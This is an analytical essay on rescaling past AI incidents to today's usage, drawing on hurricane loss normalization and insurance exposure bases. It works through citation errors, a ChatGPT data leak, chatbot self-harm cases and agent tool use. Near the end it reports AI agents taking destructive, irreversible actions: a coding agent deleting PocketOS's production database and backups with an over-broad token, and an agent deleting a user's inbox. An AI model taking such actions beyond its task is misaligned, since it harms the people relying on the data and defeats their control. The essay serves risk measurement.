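# Rescaling past AI incidents to today's level of use

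## What does it mean to rescale a past AI failure to today's use?

Rescaling a past AI failure means estimating how much harm the same failure would do at today's level of use. Insurers do this with old hurricanes by estimating the damage they would do to the buildings that stand on the coast now. It is worth trying with AI because use has grown quickly, so a failure that harmed few people when a system had few users could harm many more today.

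Rescaling a past AI failure means estimating how often it would happen, and what it would cost, at today's level of use. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, has an entry dated 24 January 2025 about a lawyer in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*. A court sanctioned the lawyer over citation errors that it attributed to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case as Incident 1577, among the entries added between May and July 2026. ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, a factor of 2.8, according to figures collected in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). If lawyers make up the same share of users as before, and check their citations no better, courts should see nearly three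 such cases for every one they saw in early 2025. Estimating the cost in dollars would also require knowing the size of the sanction, the hours that the court and the other side lost, and the number of similar errors that nobody caught.

### How the method works for hurricanes

Hurricane researchers call this kind of rescaling loss normalization, a method Pielke and Landsea introduced in 1998. A recent version, *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the damage reported at the time by three growth ratios, for prices, real wealth per person, and the population of the coastal counties that the storm's strongest winds crossed. Hurricane Alicia did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. By 2022, prices had risen by a factor of 2.48, real wealth per American by 2.07, and the population of the two counties in Alicia's path by 1.87. Multiplied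 together, these ratios come to 9.6, so the same storm would have done about $28.8 billion of damage in 2022. The population ratio covers only the counties in the storm's path because growth elsewhere doesn't add houses that the storm could damage. For Katrina, this ratio is below one because the counties it hit have lost people since 2005.

Muller and colleagues state that their formula does not adjust for vulnerability, meaning how much damage a building takes from a storm of a given strength, even though Florida has tightened its building codes considerably. Katrina gives a rough idea of how much this can matter. Normalization puts its loss at $234 billion in 2022 terms. The reinsurer Swiss Re instead ran a catastrophe model of a Katrina-like storm against the New Orleans of 2020, with its rebuilt flood defences, and concluded that the loss could exceed $175 billion. Two years of inflation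 and rising wealth explain part of the gap. Muller and colleagues attribute the rest to the levees, which failed in the historical storm but hold in some of the model's outcomes. The same caution applies to AI, probably with more force, because developers replace models much faster than cities rebuild levees. A rescaled loss estimates what the old fault would do to today's users, without establishing whether today's systems still have it.

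### Four factors behind a recorded loss

In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. Near-harms therefore add to the count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which entered the database as Incident 8.

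Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur, a definition that Mengesha and colleagues take from the way epidemiologists think about disease. Miles driven, conversations held and actions taken by a piece of software are all ways of counting it. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and severity is the loss that one harmful event causes. Multiplying exposure by harm rate gives the number of harmful events, and multiplying again by their average severity gives the actual loss. Only part of that loss ever reaches a database or a newspaper. The recorded share is that part, as a fraction of the whole. Hence:

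recorded loss = recorded share × exposure × harm rate × severity

This breakdown is true by definition. It is useful because anyone who points to a rise in recorded losses then has to say which of the four terms changed.

The recorded share in this equation is a share of losses, which can differ a lot from the share of events. News-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. A database could therefore record one event in a hundred but half of the losses, if it records the expensive events.

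To illustrate the equation, suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, one in 100,000 goes wrong, and each failure costs $1,000. Suppose also that the press reports one failure in ten, regardless of cost. The table shows the result for that year and for a following year in which a single factor doubles.

| What doubles | Actual failures | Actual loss | Recorded incidents | Recorded loss |
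| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (first year) | 100 | $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Exposure, to 20 million conversations | 200 | $200,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Harm rate, to 1 in 50,000 | 200 | $200,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Recorded share, to 1 in 5 | 100 | $100,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Severity, to $2,000 per failure | 100 | $200,000 | 10 | $20,000 |

The recorded loss doubles in every row after the first. The incident count doubles in three of those rows, and a reader who has only the count cannot tell them apart, even though in one of them only journalists' attention has changed. Greater severity does not change the count unless costlier failures attract more coverage, in which case the count rises because a larger share of failures is recorded.

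Santoro (2026) makes the same point about real data in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. If reported AI harms double in a year, he writes, systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. (The recorded share, as used here, covers both reporting and detection.) Each explanation calls for a different response from a regulator. More than one can be true at once, and with AI that seems the most likely case, since a product that gains users also gains reporters who write about it.

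### Dividing, multiplying and replaying

People who talk about adjusting AI harms for use may have any of three calculations in mind, and the results are not interchangeable.

Dividing a count of incidents by exposure gives a rate. In the first year of the example, 10 recorded incidents over 10 million conversations give a rate of one per million. The true harm rate is ten times higher, one per 100,000, because only a tenth of harms were recorded. These rates are for comparing periods or products, and the comparison is fair only if the same share of harms is recorded in each. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on stable biases cancelling out between periods. Dividing by exposure is the right calculation for finding out whether AI has become safer per unit of use.

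A rescaled record is a past total multiplied by the scale factor, which is exposure now divided by exposure then. If the chatbot in the example now handles 30 million conversations a year, the scale factor is 3, and the first year's 10 incidents and $10,000 become 30 incidents and $30,000. This calculation assumes that the harm rate and severity have not changed. It also keeps the old recorded share, so the $30,000 is only the loss that would be recorded. The actual loss would be $300,000 under the same assumptions.

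Replaying takes a single event and runs it against today's users. Depending on the kind of event, growth in use means either more events or a more severe one. The sanctioned lawyer in the Frontier Airlines case filed work containing bad citations in one lawsuit. If ChatGPT had ten times as many users, that incident would be no larger, but more lawyers would make the same mistake in other lawsuits, each a separate incident. Incident 1585 in the same database is a small instance of a shared failure, in which one fault harms many users because they depend on the same system. The automated moderation system of the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users in July 2026 over harmless images. If twice as many people had been posting such images, the same fault would have banned about 16,000, and it would still be one incident.

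Hurricanes resemble the Discord case. They strike a coast about as often whether it is empty or crowded, and the number of houses affects only how much each storm destroys. Most chatbot errors, by contrast, become more frequent as use grows, because each use is another chance for error. The hurricane formula therefore applies directly to shared failures, but for scattered individual failures it applies only to the total over many events. Multiplying the cost of one lawyer's mistake by 2.8 would describe a larger mistake that nobody has reason to expect.

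### What the record holds

All of these calculations start from a record of past incidents. There are several, and they overlap.

Of the AI incident databases, the AI Incident Database is the most closely curated by human editors. Anyone can submit a report, and people review it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in May 2026, but several reports often describe one incident, and incident numbers had reached only 1618 by the end of July. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) carries the yearly series from 2012 to 2025. According to its notes, editors continue to add incidents to past years, and the counts are probably too low, especially for regions with little media coverage.

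The database's growth rate is a poor guide to how often harm occurs. Atherton reported 108 new entries for the three months to the end of January 2026, against the 148 for May to July. But the later batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a surgical injury from 2023. It also includes at least fifteen entries about manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton found many of these after he noticed reports about an election, began reading the local press and worked backwards. His search sharply raised the recorded share for Kosovo, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

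The largest collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD (2025) builds by automatically processing news articles. It held about 17,048 incidents and hazards when its newest entries dated from mid-September 2026. A hazard is an event that could have led to harm, so the total is not a count of harms. Monthly figures reached 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging above 300 over the preceding months, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD has also observed that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts crudely for exposure, using the volume of news as a proxy for the volume of use.

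In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the monitor's entries with those of the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC. They screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates across all three collections. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, with 6,129 from the monitor and 2,872 from the other two.

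MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database, but it adds no new events. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models read the database's reports and sort them into categories, so agreement between the two sources doesn't confirm either. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents. The largest group, with 567, concerned malicious actors, and 314 concerned failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. Each incident is rated for ten kinds of harm, from physical to financial, on ordinal scales such as minor, moderate and severe. Giudici and colleagues note that numerical severity in such repositories is often noisy or missing. Ordinal ratings can be used to rank incidents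 but not to rescale them, because rescaling requires a quantity that can be multiplied.

Among Incidents 1471 to 1592, seven titles state a sum of money, from about $2,000 that a man in Indore, India, lost to an imitation of a relative's voice to $75 million in proceeds that investigators or reporters linked to scam networks. All seven involve scams or the manipulation of an automated trading bot, where the sum is what someone took. The news stories behind the other entries may contain some figures. But a false arrest or a fabricated quotation has no inherent dollar amount, and nobody is required to estimate one.

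An entry in an incident database also does not reliably represent one harm. Paeth and colleagues note that a chatbot with millions of users can make the same error thousands of times, and editors have to decide whether that is one incident or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database they found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these instances came from two entries that summarised behaviour across whole populations of users or chatbots. In the OECD monitor, by contrast, matches outnumbered cases. The search returned 77 matches for American cases in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories.

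The number of uses behind an event is the hardest information to find. Self-driving cars are the main exception, as Santoro notes, because regulators can see both miles driven and crashes. For most other kinds of AI harm, Mengesha and colleagues found that data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. The companies running the systems could supply much of this data from their own logs, but they seldom volunteer even the incidents. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with company filings to the US securities regulator. An analyst who wants a scale factor therefore has to find the number of uses elsewhere. The figures of 300 million and 850 million in the Frontier Airlines example came from published user statistics, which count everyone who opens ChatGPT in a given week, though very few of them are drafting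 a court filing.

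## Which measure of use should a past failure be scaled by?

The factor of 2.8 in the Frontier Airlines example came from counting ChatGPT's weekly users. Counting messages, or money spent on AI, would have given a larger factor. The factor therefore depends on the exposure measure, the quantity used to count opportunities for harm. A useful test of a measure is whether doubling it, with everything else fixed, would double the expected harm. Which measures pass depends on how the failure happened.

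### What insurers ask of a measure

Insurers have dealt with this problem for about a century, because the price of a policy has to rise with the risk it covers. They call the measure an exposure base. In *Notes on Exposure and Premium Bases*, Dorweiler (1929) wrote that it should vary roughly in proportion to the hazard and be practical, preferably something already in use. Actuaries still teach much the same criteria. BattleActs, a study guide for actuarial exams, gives the rule that a policy with two exposures should have twice the expected loss of a similar policy with one.

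Some measures pass this test easily. *Exposure Bases Revisited* (Bouska, 1989) gives the example of malpractice cover, where two physicians with the same specialty in the same territory cost twice as much to insure as one. It is much harder to find a measure that passes for insurance against lawsuits over directors' decisions, since a company with twice as many directors probably doesn't face twice the losses. Bouska suggests that insurers may be reluctant to sell this cover because they haven't found a measure that works.

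Even a measure that passes is only a stand-in for exposure. A parked car in a locked garage has almost no chance of a collision, and the same car on a crowded street with a drunk driver has a high one, but insurers charge for both by the month. The average is good enough for them because they insure many cars and the mix of garages and crowded streets changes slowly. It is doubtful that the mix of AI uses changes as slowly. A chatbot used mostly for poems in 2023 and for medical questions in 2025 could have the same number of users in both years but very different exposure.

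The second criterion is that the measure can be counted in practice. *Ratemaking* (2001), a chapter in the Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook for actuaries, observes that the best measure for product liability might be the number of products currently in use, which is generally impossible to determine. Insurers use sales instead. As Bouska points out, sales don't work as a measure for a manufacturer that has closed, because it sells nothing while its products continue to injure people. AI-written software has the same problem. Code that a programmer wrote with a chatbot in 2024 can fail in 2026, and the number of messages sent in 2026 is a poor measure of how much of that code is still running.

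A measure should also be hard to manipulate. Bouska describes insurers' staff entering low exposure estimates to offer a customer a lower price. The companies that hold AI usage data also have an interest in how safe their products look, and a smaller unit gives a smaller rate. A developer could truthfully report failures per billion words generated when failures per customer would sound much worse.

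Finally, the measure should keep the same meaning over time and still change when exposure changes. Switching measures is disruptive. In 1986 and 1987, American insurers changed the basis for shops' general liability cover from floor area to gross sales. Their historical losses referred to floor area, and the switch changed premiums so much that the industry's rating bureau phased in the changes over five years. If an analyst scales 2023 incidents by users and 2025 incidents by spending, the two totals cannot sensibly be added.

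Sometimes one measure isn't enough, as in aviation. Insurers rate aircraft liability on revenue-passenger miles, according to Bouska, with each unit being one paying passenger flown one mile. But accidents cluster around take-off and landing, and a flight has one of each whether it lasts one hour or fourteen, so safety statisticians count departures as well as distance. Suppose two airlines each make a million flights and have one accident a year, but the first airline's flights average 500 miles and the second's average 5,000. The two are equally safe per departure, but the second looks ten times safer per mile because its flights are longer. If the second airline then doubled the length of its routes without adding flights, scaling by distance would predict two accidents a year, while scaling by departures would predict one, which is probably closer.

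Chatbot use can similarly be counted in conversations or in messages. A wrong answer to a simple question can occur in even a short conversation, but other failures develop over many messages. Mengesha and colleagues note that models differ in how far their responses to people in distress degrade over long conversations, and that many of the people whose suicides made the news had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Counting messages would reflect growth in long conversations, which a count of conversations would leave out, but it would treat a thousand single-message conversations as equal to one conversation of a thousand messages.

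### One set of harms, three rates

Santoro finds three plausible measures of use for AI in hospitals. The smallest unit is the model output, meaning any prediction, risk score or alert the software generates, whether or not anyone looks at it. The next is the AI-assisted decision, in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter, meaning any visit or stay during which an AI system was active in any way.

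For example, a hypothetical hospital records ten injuries connected with AI in one year. The next year, it treats slightly more patients, clinicians consult its AI software twice as often, and the vendor updates the software to recalculate each patient's risk score every twenty minutes instead of every hour.

| Exposure measure | Count in year 1 | Injuries per 100,000 | Count in year 2 | Scale factor | Injuries rescaled to year 2 |
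| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model output | 4,000,000 | 0.25 | 12,000,000 | 3 | 30 |
| AI-assisted decision | 50,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Patient encounter | 20,000 | 50 | 22,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

The rates differ by a factor of 200, which is harmless as long as nobody compares a rate per output with a rate per encounter. The differences in the last column are a bigger problem, because all three entries are numbers of injuries. They differ by almost a factor of three because the three measures of use grew at different speeds. If all three measures had doubled, scaling by any of them would have given 20 injuries, and the choice would not have mattered for rescaling.

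The best prediction depends on how the ten injuries happened. If clinicians followed bad recommendations, the number of AI-assisted decisions is the natural measure, and 20 is the best estimate. If the software failed to flag patients who were getting worse, there was no AI-assisted decision to count. Each patient was one chance to miss something, so the number of encounters is a better measure and the estimate is closer to 11. An estimate of 30 is hard to justify, because recalculating a score three times as often does not expose patients to three times as many chances of injury, and might even catch some patients' decline earlier.

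Ranking the measures by practicality gives a different order. Santoro writes that tracing a particular output to a particular injury would take more documentation than hospital systems support. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most records don't. Encounters are the easiest to approximate but the crudest measure, because they give equal weight to an encounter in which AI drove the diagnosis and one in which it did something trivial in the background. Santoro adds that even a perfect count of AI-assisted decisions would not establish that AI caused the injuries, which requires a comparison with patients treated without it. Some of the ten injuries might have happened anyway, and the number of such injuries should grow with the number of patients, not with the use of AI.

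His example of hiring software shows the problem with a measure that can barely rise any further. By one estimate he cites, 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. An analyst who counted adopting companies would therefore get a scale factor of about one for any future year, even if the software went from sorting applications to rejecting most of them. The relevant measure is the number of hiring decisions the software shapes, but no one collects that data.

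### Writing the question down first

Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent these mistakes by having the analyst write a question before looking for data. The question has four parts (SORT). The Subject is who or what is at risk, the Opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, the Risk event is the harm to count, and the Timeframe is the period of observation. The template is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In their main example, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, the opportunity is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is that the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

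The subject and the opportunity together define the exposure measure. For the Frontier Airlines case, a reasonable question is how many of the filings that lawyers draft with a chatbot for American courts contain false citations each year. The exposure is then the number of such chatbot-drafted filings. ChatGPT's weekly users are a rather distant proxy for that number, because lawyers may have adopted chatbots faster than everyone else, or the sanctions may have frightened them off.

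Once the question is fixed, the analyst looks for evidence in four tiers:

- At tier 1, an authoritative source gives the number directly, as crash reports to a regulator do.
- At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources and proxies into an estimate.
- At tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range.
- At tier 4, the analyst abstains, because the range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

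Harm and exposure each get a tier, and the weaker one sets the confidence in the result.

Exposure data rarely reach tier 1. Even for self-driving cars, where American regulators receive crash reports directly, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the miles driven from several sources. The industry association's annual estimates cover periods that shift from year to year, so they interpolated between them and filled in 2025 from the milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, announces on social media. They estimated about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, an increase by a factor of 3.3.

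The estimate for self-harm took more steps. It started from ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and kept the roughly 18% of users who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Applying that share to every week gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

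The number of American users grew about sevenfold from the start of the period to its end, while annual conversations grew only threefold, because each annual figure adds up a whole year of growth. The factor of seven applies when estimating how often a single failure from January 2024 would happen in December 2025, and the factor of three applies when converting all the failures of 2024 into an equivalent total for 2025.

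The second is that the 0.15% cancels out of the growth factor. Mengesha and colleagues apply the same share to every month, so their count of sensitive conversations grows exactly as fast as their count of users. People probably became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, in which case the true factor is higher. In a survey the paper cites, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice as many as the year before.

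The paper also has a simple way of expressing how uncertain an estimate is. The analyst picks an uncertainty factor, *u*, such that the truth lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u* with 95% probability. For exposure in the self-harm example, the researchers used 1.5. A scale factor is a ratio of two such estimates, and if their errors are independent and log-normal, as the paper assumes, the uncertainty factor of the ratio is

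*u*(ratio) = exp( √( (ln *u*₁)² + (ln *u*₂)² ) )

With 1.5 for both years, this comes to about 1.8, so the threefold growth in conversations could be between 1.7-fold and 5.3-fold. Errors that are the same in both years would cancel and narrow the range, but the range still gives a fair idea of how precise a good tier 2 scale factor is.

In other cases, the choice of measure matters more than this kind of uncertainty. For wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, Mengesha and colleagues approximate exposure by the share of American jurisdictions whose police use facial recognition, which they estimate at 25% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. This gives a scale factor of less than 1.1. They also cite a report that police searches on one commercial system doubled over about the same period. Searches would be the better measure because each of these arrests starts with one, but nobody systematically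 counts searches by state and local police. Analysts can get the share of jurisdictions, but it probably understates the growth in use.

Scams are harder to rescale, because exposure depends on what criminals do. For investment scams that use deepfakes (synthetic video, images or voices), one available measure is the number of Americans online. It has been stable since 2023 at about 96% of adults, so the scale factor is one. Security companies, however, report that deepfakes detected worldwide rose fourfold from 2023 to 2024, and that deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres rose 1,300% from 2024 to 2025. Those figures cover different places and targets, and companies that sell protection against deepfakes have a reason to publish large ones. Attempts are still the right kind of measure, because a person whom no scammer contacts is not exposed. Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify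 the trend in these scams, and the trend in a rescaled total should also go unclassified.

### Users, messages, tokens and spending

Nobody publishes the count needed to scale most failures of chatbots and similar systems, so the analyst has to use a general measure of AI use instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI, discusses the biases of several such measures.

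**User counts** are the easiest measure to find because companies often announce them. A weekly or monthly count shows how many people use a product but not how much each person uses it, so someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who spends six hours a day in conversation. Trout and colleagues add that user counts miss almost all business use, because when a company builds ChatGPT's underlying model into its own customer service, its customers aren't counted as ChatGPT users.

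**Messages** capture some of that intensity. Each message is also a chance for a wrong answer, so messages are a natural measure for errors of fact, bad advice and false citations. However, the published series covers only ChatGPT and gives a question about a drug dose the same weight as a request for a limerick. A message that starts dozens of separate actions by an AI agent also counts only once.

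**Tokens** are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. They come closest to measuring how much work the models do, which makes them a poor guide to how many people rely on the results. According to Trout and colleagues, reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance. If a model that used to answer a question in 300 tokens now takes 6,000, scaling by tokens multiplies the exposure by twenty, even though one person still receives one answer and that answer is, if anything, more likely to be right. Google's totals have another problem, because the company runs AI on every search query. Tokens might suit errors in computer code, where each extra line can contain another bug, but only after the reasoning tokens are subtracted.

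**Spending** usually means what businesses pay for access to models through an API, which lets one company's software call another company's model. It covers the business use that user counts miss but omits models that companies run in-house. Its main weakness, familiar to insurers, is that it depends on price as well as volume. Bouska observes that a shop selling expensive imported shoes can have the same receipts as a discount shop while having far fewer customers who might slip on the floor. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling, so spending understates the growth in volume.

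It is hard to estimate how much to correct spending for falling prices. Trout and colleagues decided against a correction because businesses use a shifting mix of cheap models for routine work and the most advanced models for difficult work, and prices of the advanced models have not fallen as quickly. Reasoning also counteracts the effect of falling prices, since it uses extra tokens that customers generally pay for. Suppose spending grows 25-fold while the average price per token halves. Customers are then buying 50 times as many tokens. If each task now takes four times as many tokens as before, they are completing only 12.5 times as many tasks. Spending growth can therefore be well below the growth in tokens but well above the growth in completed tasks.

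The growth figures cover different periods, so the last column of the table gives each as an average yearly rate. Mengesha and colleagues collected the user figures, and the other two rows come from Trout and colleagues.

| Measure | Period | Total growth | Average growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT weekly users | January 2024 to December 2025 | 6.1-fold (140 million to about 850 million) | 2.6-fold |
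| ChatGPT daily messages | 2024 to 2025 | 5.8-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Business spending on AI through APIs | 2023 to 2025 | 25-fold | 5-fold |

Tokens are left out because providers count them differently. The share of firms that use AI at all is also left out because it is a better indicator of how much the economy depends on AI than of how often AI is used.

The first two rows can be compared because both concern the same product. Weekly users grew 2.1-fold during 2024 and 2.8-fold during 2025, so whichever twelve months the message figures cover, the average user was probably sending at least twice as many messages by the end. If lawyers increased their use as much as everyone else did, this suggests that 2.8 is too low for the false citations in the Frontier Airlines case. But 5.8 may be too high, because some of the extra messages will have been follow-up questions about the same brief,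 which don't increase the number of briefs filed.

All three series end in 2025, so a scale factor built from them adjusts a past failure to the level of use at the end of that year. The factor will be too small for late 2026 if use has kept growing.

Trout and colleagues average several of these measures into a single index of use, which makes sense for judging whether AI in general has become safer. An average is less helpful for rescaling a single failure, because it mixes measures that fit the failure with measures that don't, and there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

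### Replaying the ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The March 2023 leak is a good test because OpenAI published the share of subscribers affected and a fairly detailed account of the fault. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a temporary store and fetched it over a pool of shared connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error message, but if the leftover data was of the type the second request expected, one user saw another user's information.

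At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active then. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Separately, some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI believed that strangers actually saw the data of extremely few people, so the 1.2% is better read as the share at risk.

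OpenAI did not say how many subscribers were active, so we assume one million. On that assumption, the fault put 12,000 people's payment details at risk. Scaled by weekly users, which grew 6.1-fold from January 2024 to December 2025, the same fault at the end of 2025 would have put about 73,000 people's details at risk. Scaled by business spending on APIs, which grew 25-fold, the figure would be 300,000.

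Scaling the leak by weekly users is defensible, but scaling it by business spending on APIs isn't. The people at risk were paying subscribers, each with one set of payment details to expose, so twice as many subscribers would have meant about twice as many people at risk. The ideal measure is therefore the number of Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window. Weekly users are an acceptable substitute as long as the paying share has stayed about the same. They probably give too low a figure here, because the series starts in January 2024, ten months after the leak, and ChatGPT presumably had fewer users at the time of the leak. Business spending on APIs comes from different customers, who could double their purchases without adding any payment details to ChatGPT Plus's records. An analyst might still use it because it is the only series in the table that goes back to 2023.

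The scale factor should multiply the number of subscribers affected and leave the share affected at 1.2%. Multiplying the share by 25 would give 30%, which implies that each subscriber's risk rises when other people sign up. OpenAI's account of the fault gives no reason to think it does.

Scaling by the number of messages is harder to rule out. Payment details could leak in two ways: the system sent a subscription email to the wrong person, or a subscriber opened the page for managing a subscription and saw someone else's details. Neither involves sending a message to the chatbot, so more messages from the same subscribers would not obviously put more of them at risk. Heavier chat traffic might even reduce the risk slightly, because a leftover billing record could be exposed only if the next request on that connection expected the same type of data, and the next request would more often be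 for something else.

For the leaked conversation titles, messages are the better measure, because each use of ChatGPT during the fault was another chance for a stranger's titles to appear. Scaling by users would miss the growth in how much each person uses the product. OpenAI did not say how many titles were exposed, so there is no starting figure to multiply.

Both versions assume that the fault would again run for nine hours. OpenAI says it has since improved its logging to detect this kind of error and confirm when it has stopped. If that cut the duration to three hours and the number at risk fell in proportion, that number would drop from 73,000 to about 24,000, which is still twice the 12,000 assumed for 2023.

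## How should failures by AI agents be scaled?

Counting subscribers worked for the ChatGPT leak because each subscriber had one set of payment details to lose. AI agents act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step, and the number of agents per user isn't fixed. One person can run dozens of agents, and each can take thousands of actions while that person does something else.

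Moltbook, a forum opened in January 2026 where only AI agents can post, gives a rough idea of how far the number of agents can exceed the number of people who registered them. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a security fault there that exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. If each token belonged to one agent and each address to one person, the average person had registered about 43 agents. Some of those agents probably never did anything, so 43 wouldn't work as a conversion factor elsewhere.

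User counts can also overstate growth in exposure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the user base of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. From mid-January, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the mix of users widened and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If new users give agents smaller jobs, doubling the number of users less than doubles the exposure. As with chatbots, user counts also don't measure how much each person uses the tool, which a later Anthropic report puts at an average of 20 hours a week.

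### What to count instead

Scaling by the number of agents instead could mislead, because a product that used to give a job to one agent may now split the same job among five, with the same files at risk.

A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish. Runs are a sensible unit for failures that build up over many steps, and a laboratory that tests agents can count them exactly. A company that sells access to a model often can't, because it sees separate requests from its customers' software. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group these requests into sessions. Runs also vary widely in length. In Claude Code, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Counting turns would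 miss that change, even though the longest turns are probably where an agent can do the most damage before anyone looks.

Tool calls are easier for a provider to count. Each is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. But most tool calls can do little harm. An agent that reads 40 files before it changes one has made 41 calls but has had only one chance to break something.

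That suggests counting only irreversible actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' software. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. If agents spread from programming into finance or customer service, the irreversible share could easily rise. A tenfold increase in total calls would mean twenty times as many irreversible actions if their share doubled to 1.6%, but only five times as many if better tools halved it to 0.4%.

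The same study estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. The second figure includes any form of human involvement, not just approval of actions, and Claude had to infer it from whatever context was visible. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later, or whether some of the actions were only simulated. Because the sample was drawn from calls, long jobs with many file edits count for more than short ones.

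Supervision also varies with the task and the user. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. In Claude Code, new users let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not stopped watching. Still, scaling an early failure by the number of tool calls assumes that supervision has stayed the same, which these figures make doubtful.

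The last candidate is the value of the assets that an agent has permission to change. It is a better measure of the size of a possible loss than of the number of losses. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that an insurer should ask what authority a company has delegated to an agent, which actions need approval, and which systems the agent may modify. The paper calls the degree of autonomy a "first-order rating variable" because autonomy affects both how often claims arise and how large they are.

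These points suggest using two units. Irreversible actions of the same kind are the best available measure of how often a failure will recur, and the assets within the agent's reach should determine how much harm to expect from each failure. Even with both units, losses may not grow in proportion to the number of actions. Li mentions an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. If twice as many people connected agents to their email, twice as many inboxes would be at risk, whereas doubling each agent's actions would only raise the chance of losing a given inbox, since a deleted inbox can't be lost again unless it is restored.

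### The deleted database at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The database held the live data that customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the event as Incident 1469. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers cannot operate without the software. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage.

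The deletion took a single API call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, so the damage depended much less on the number of actions than on the agent's permissions. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the agent's access token covered the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. A narrower token would have been enough for the work, but Railway's set-up process made the wide one easier to create.

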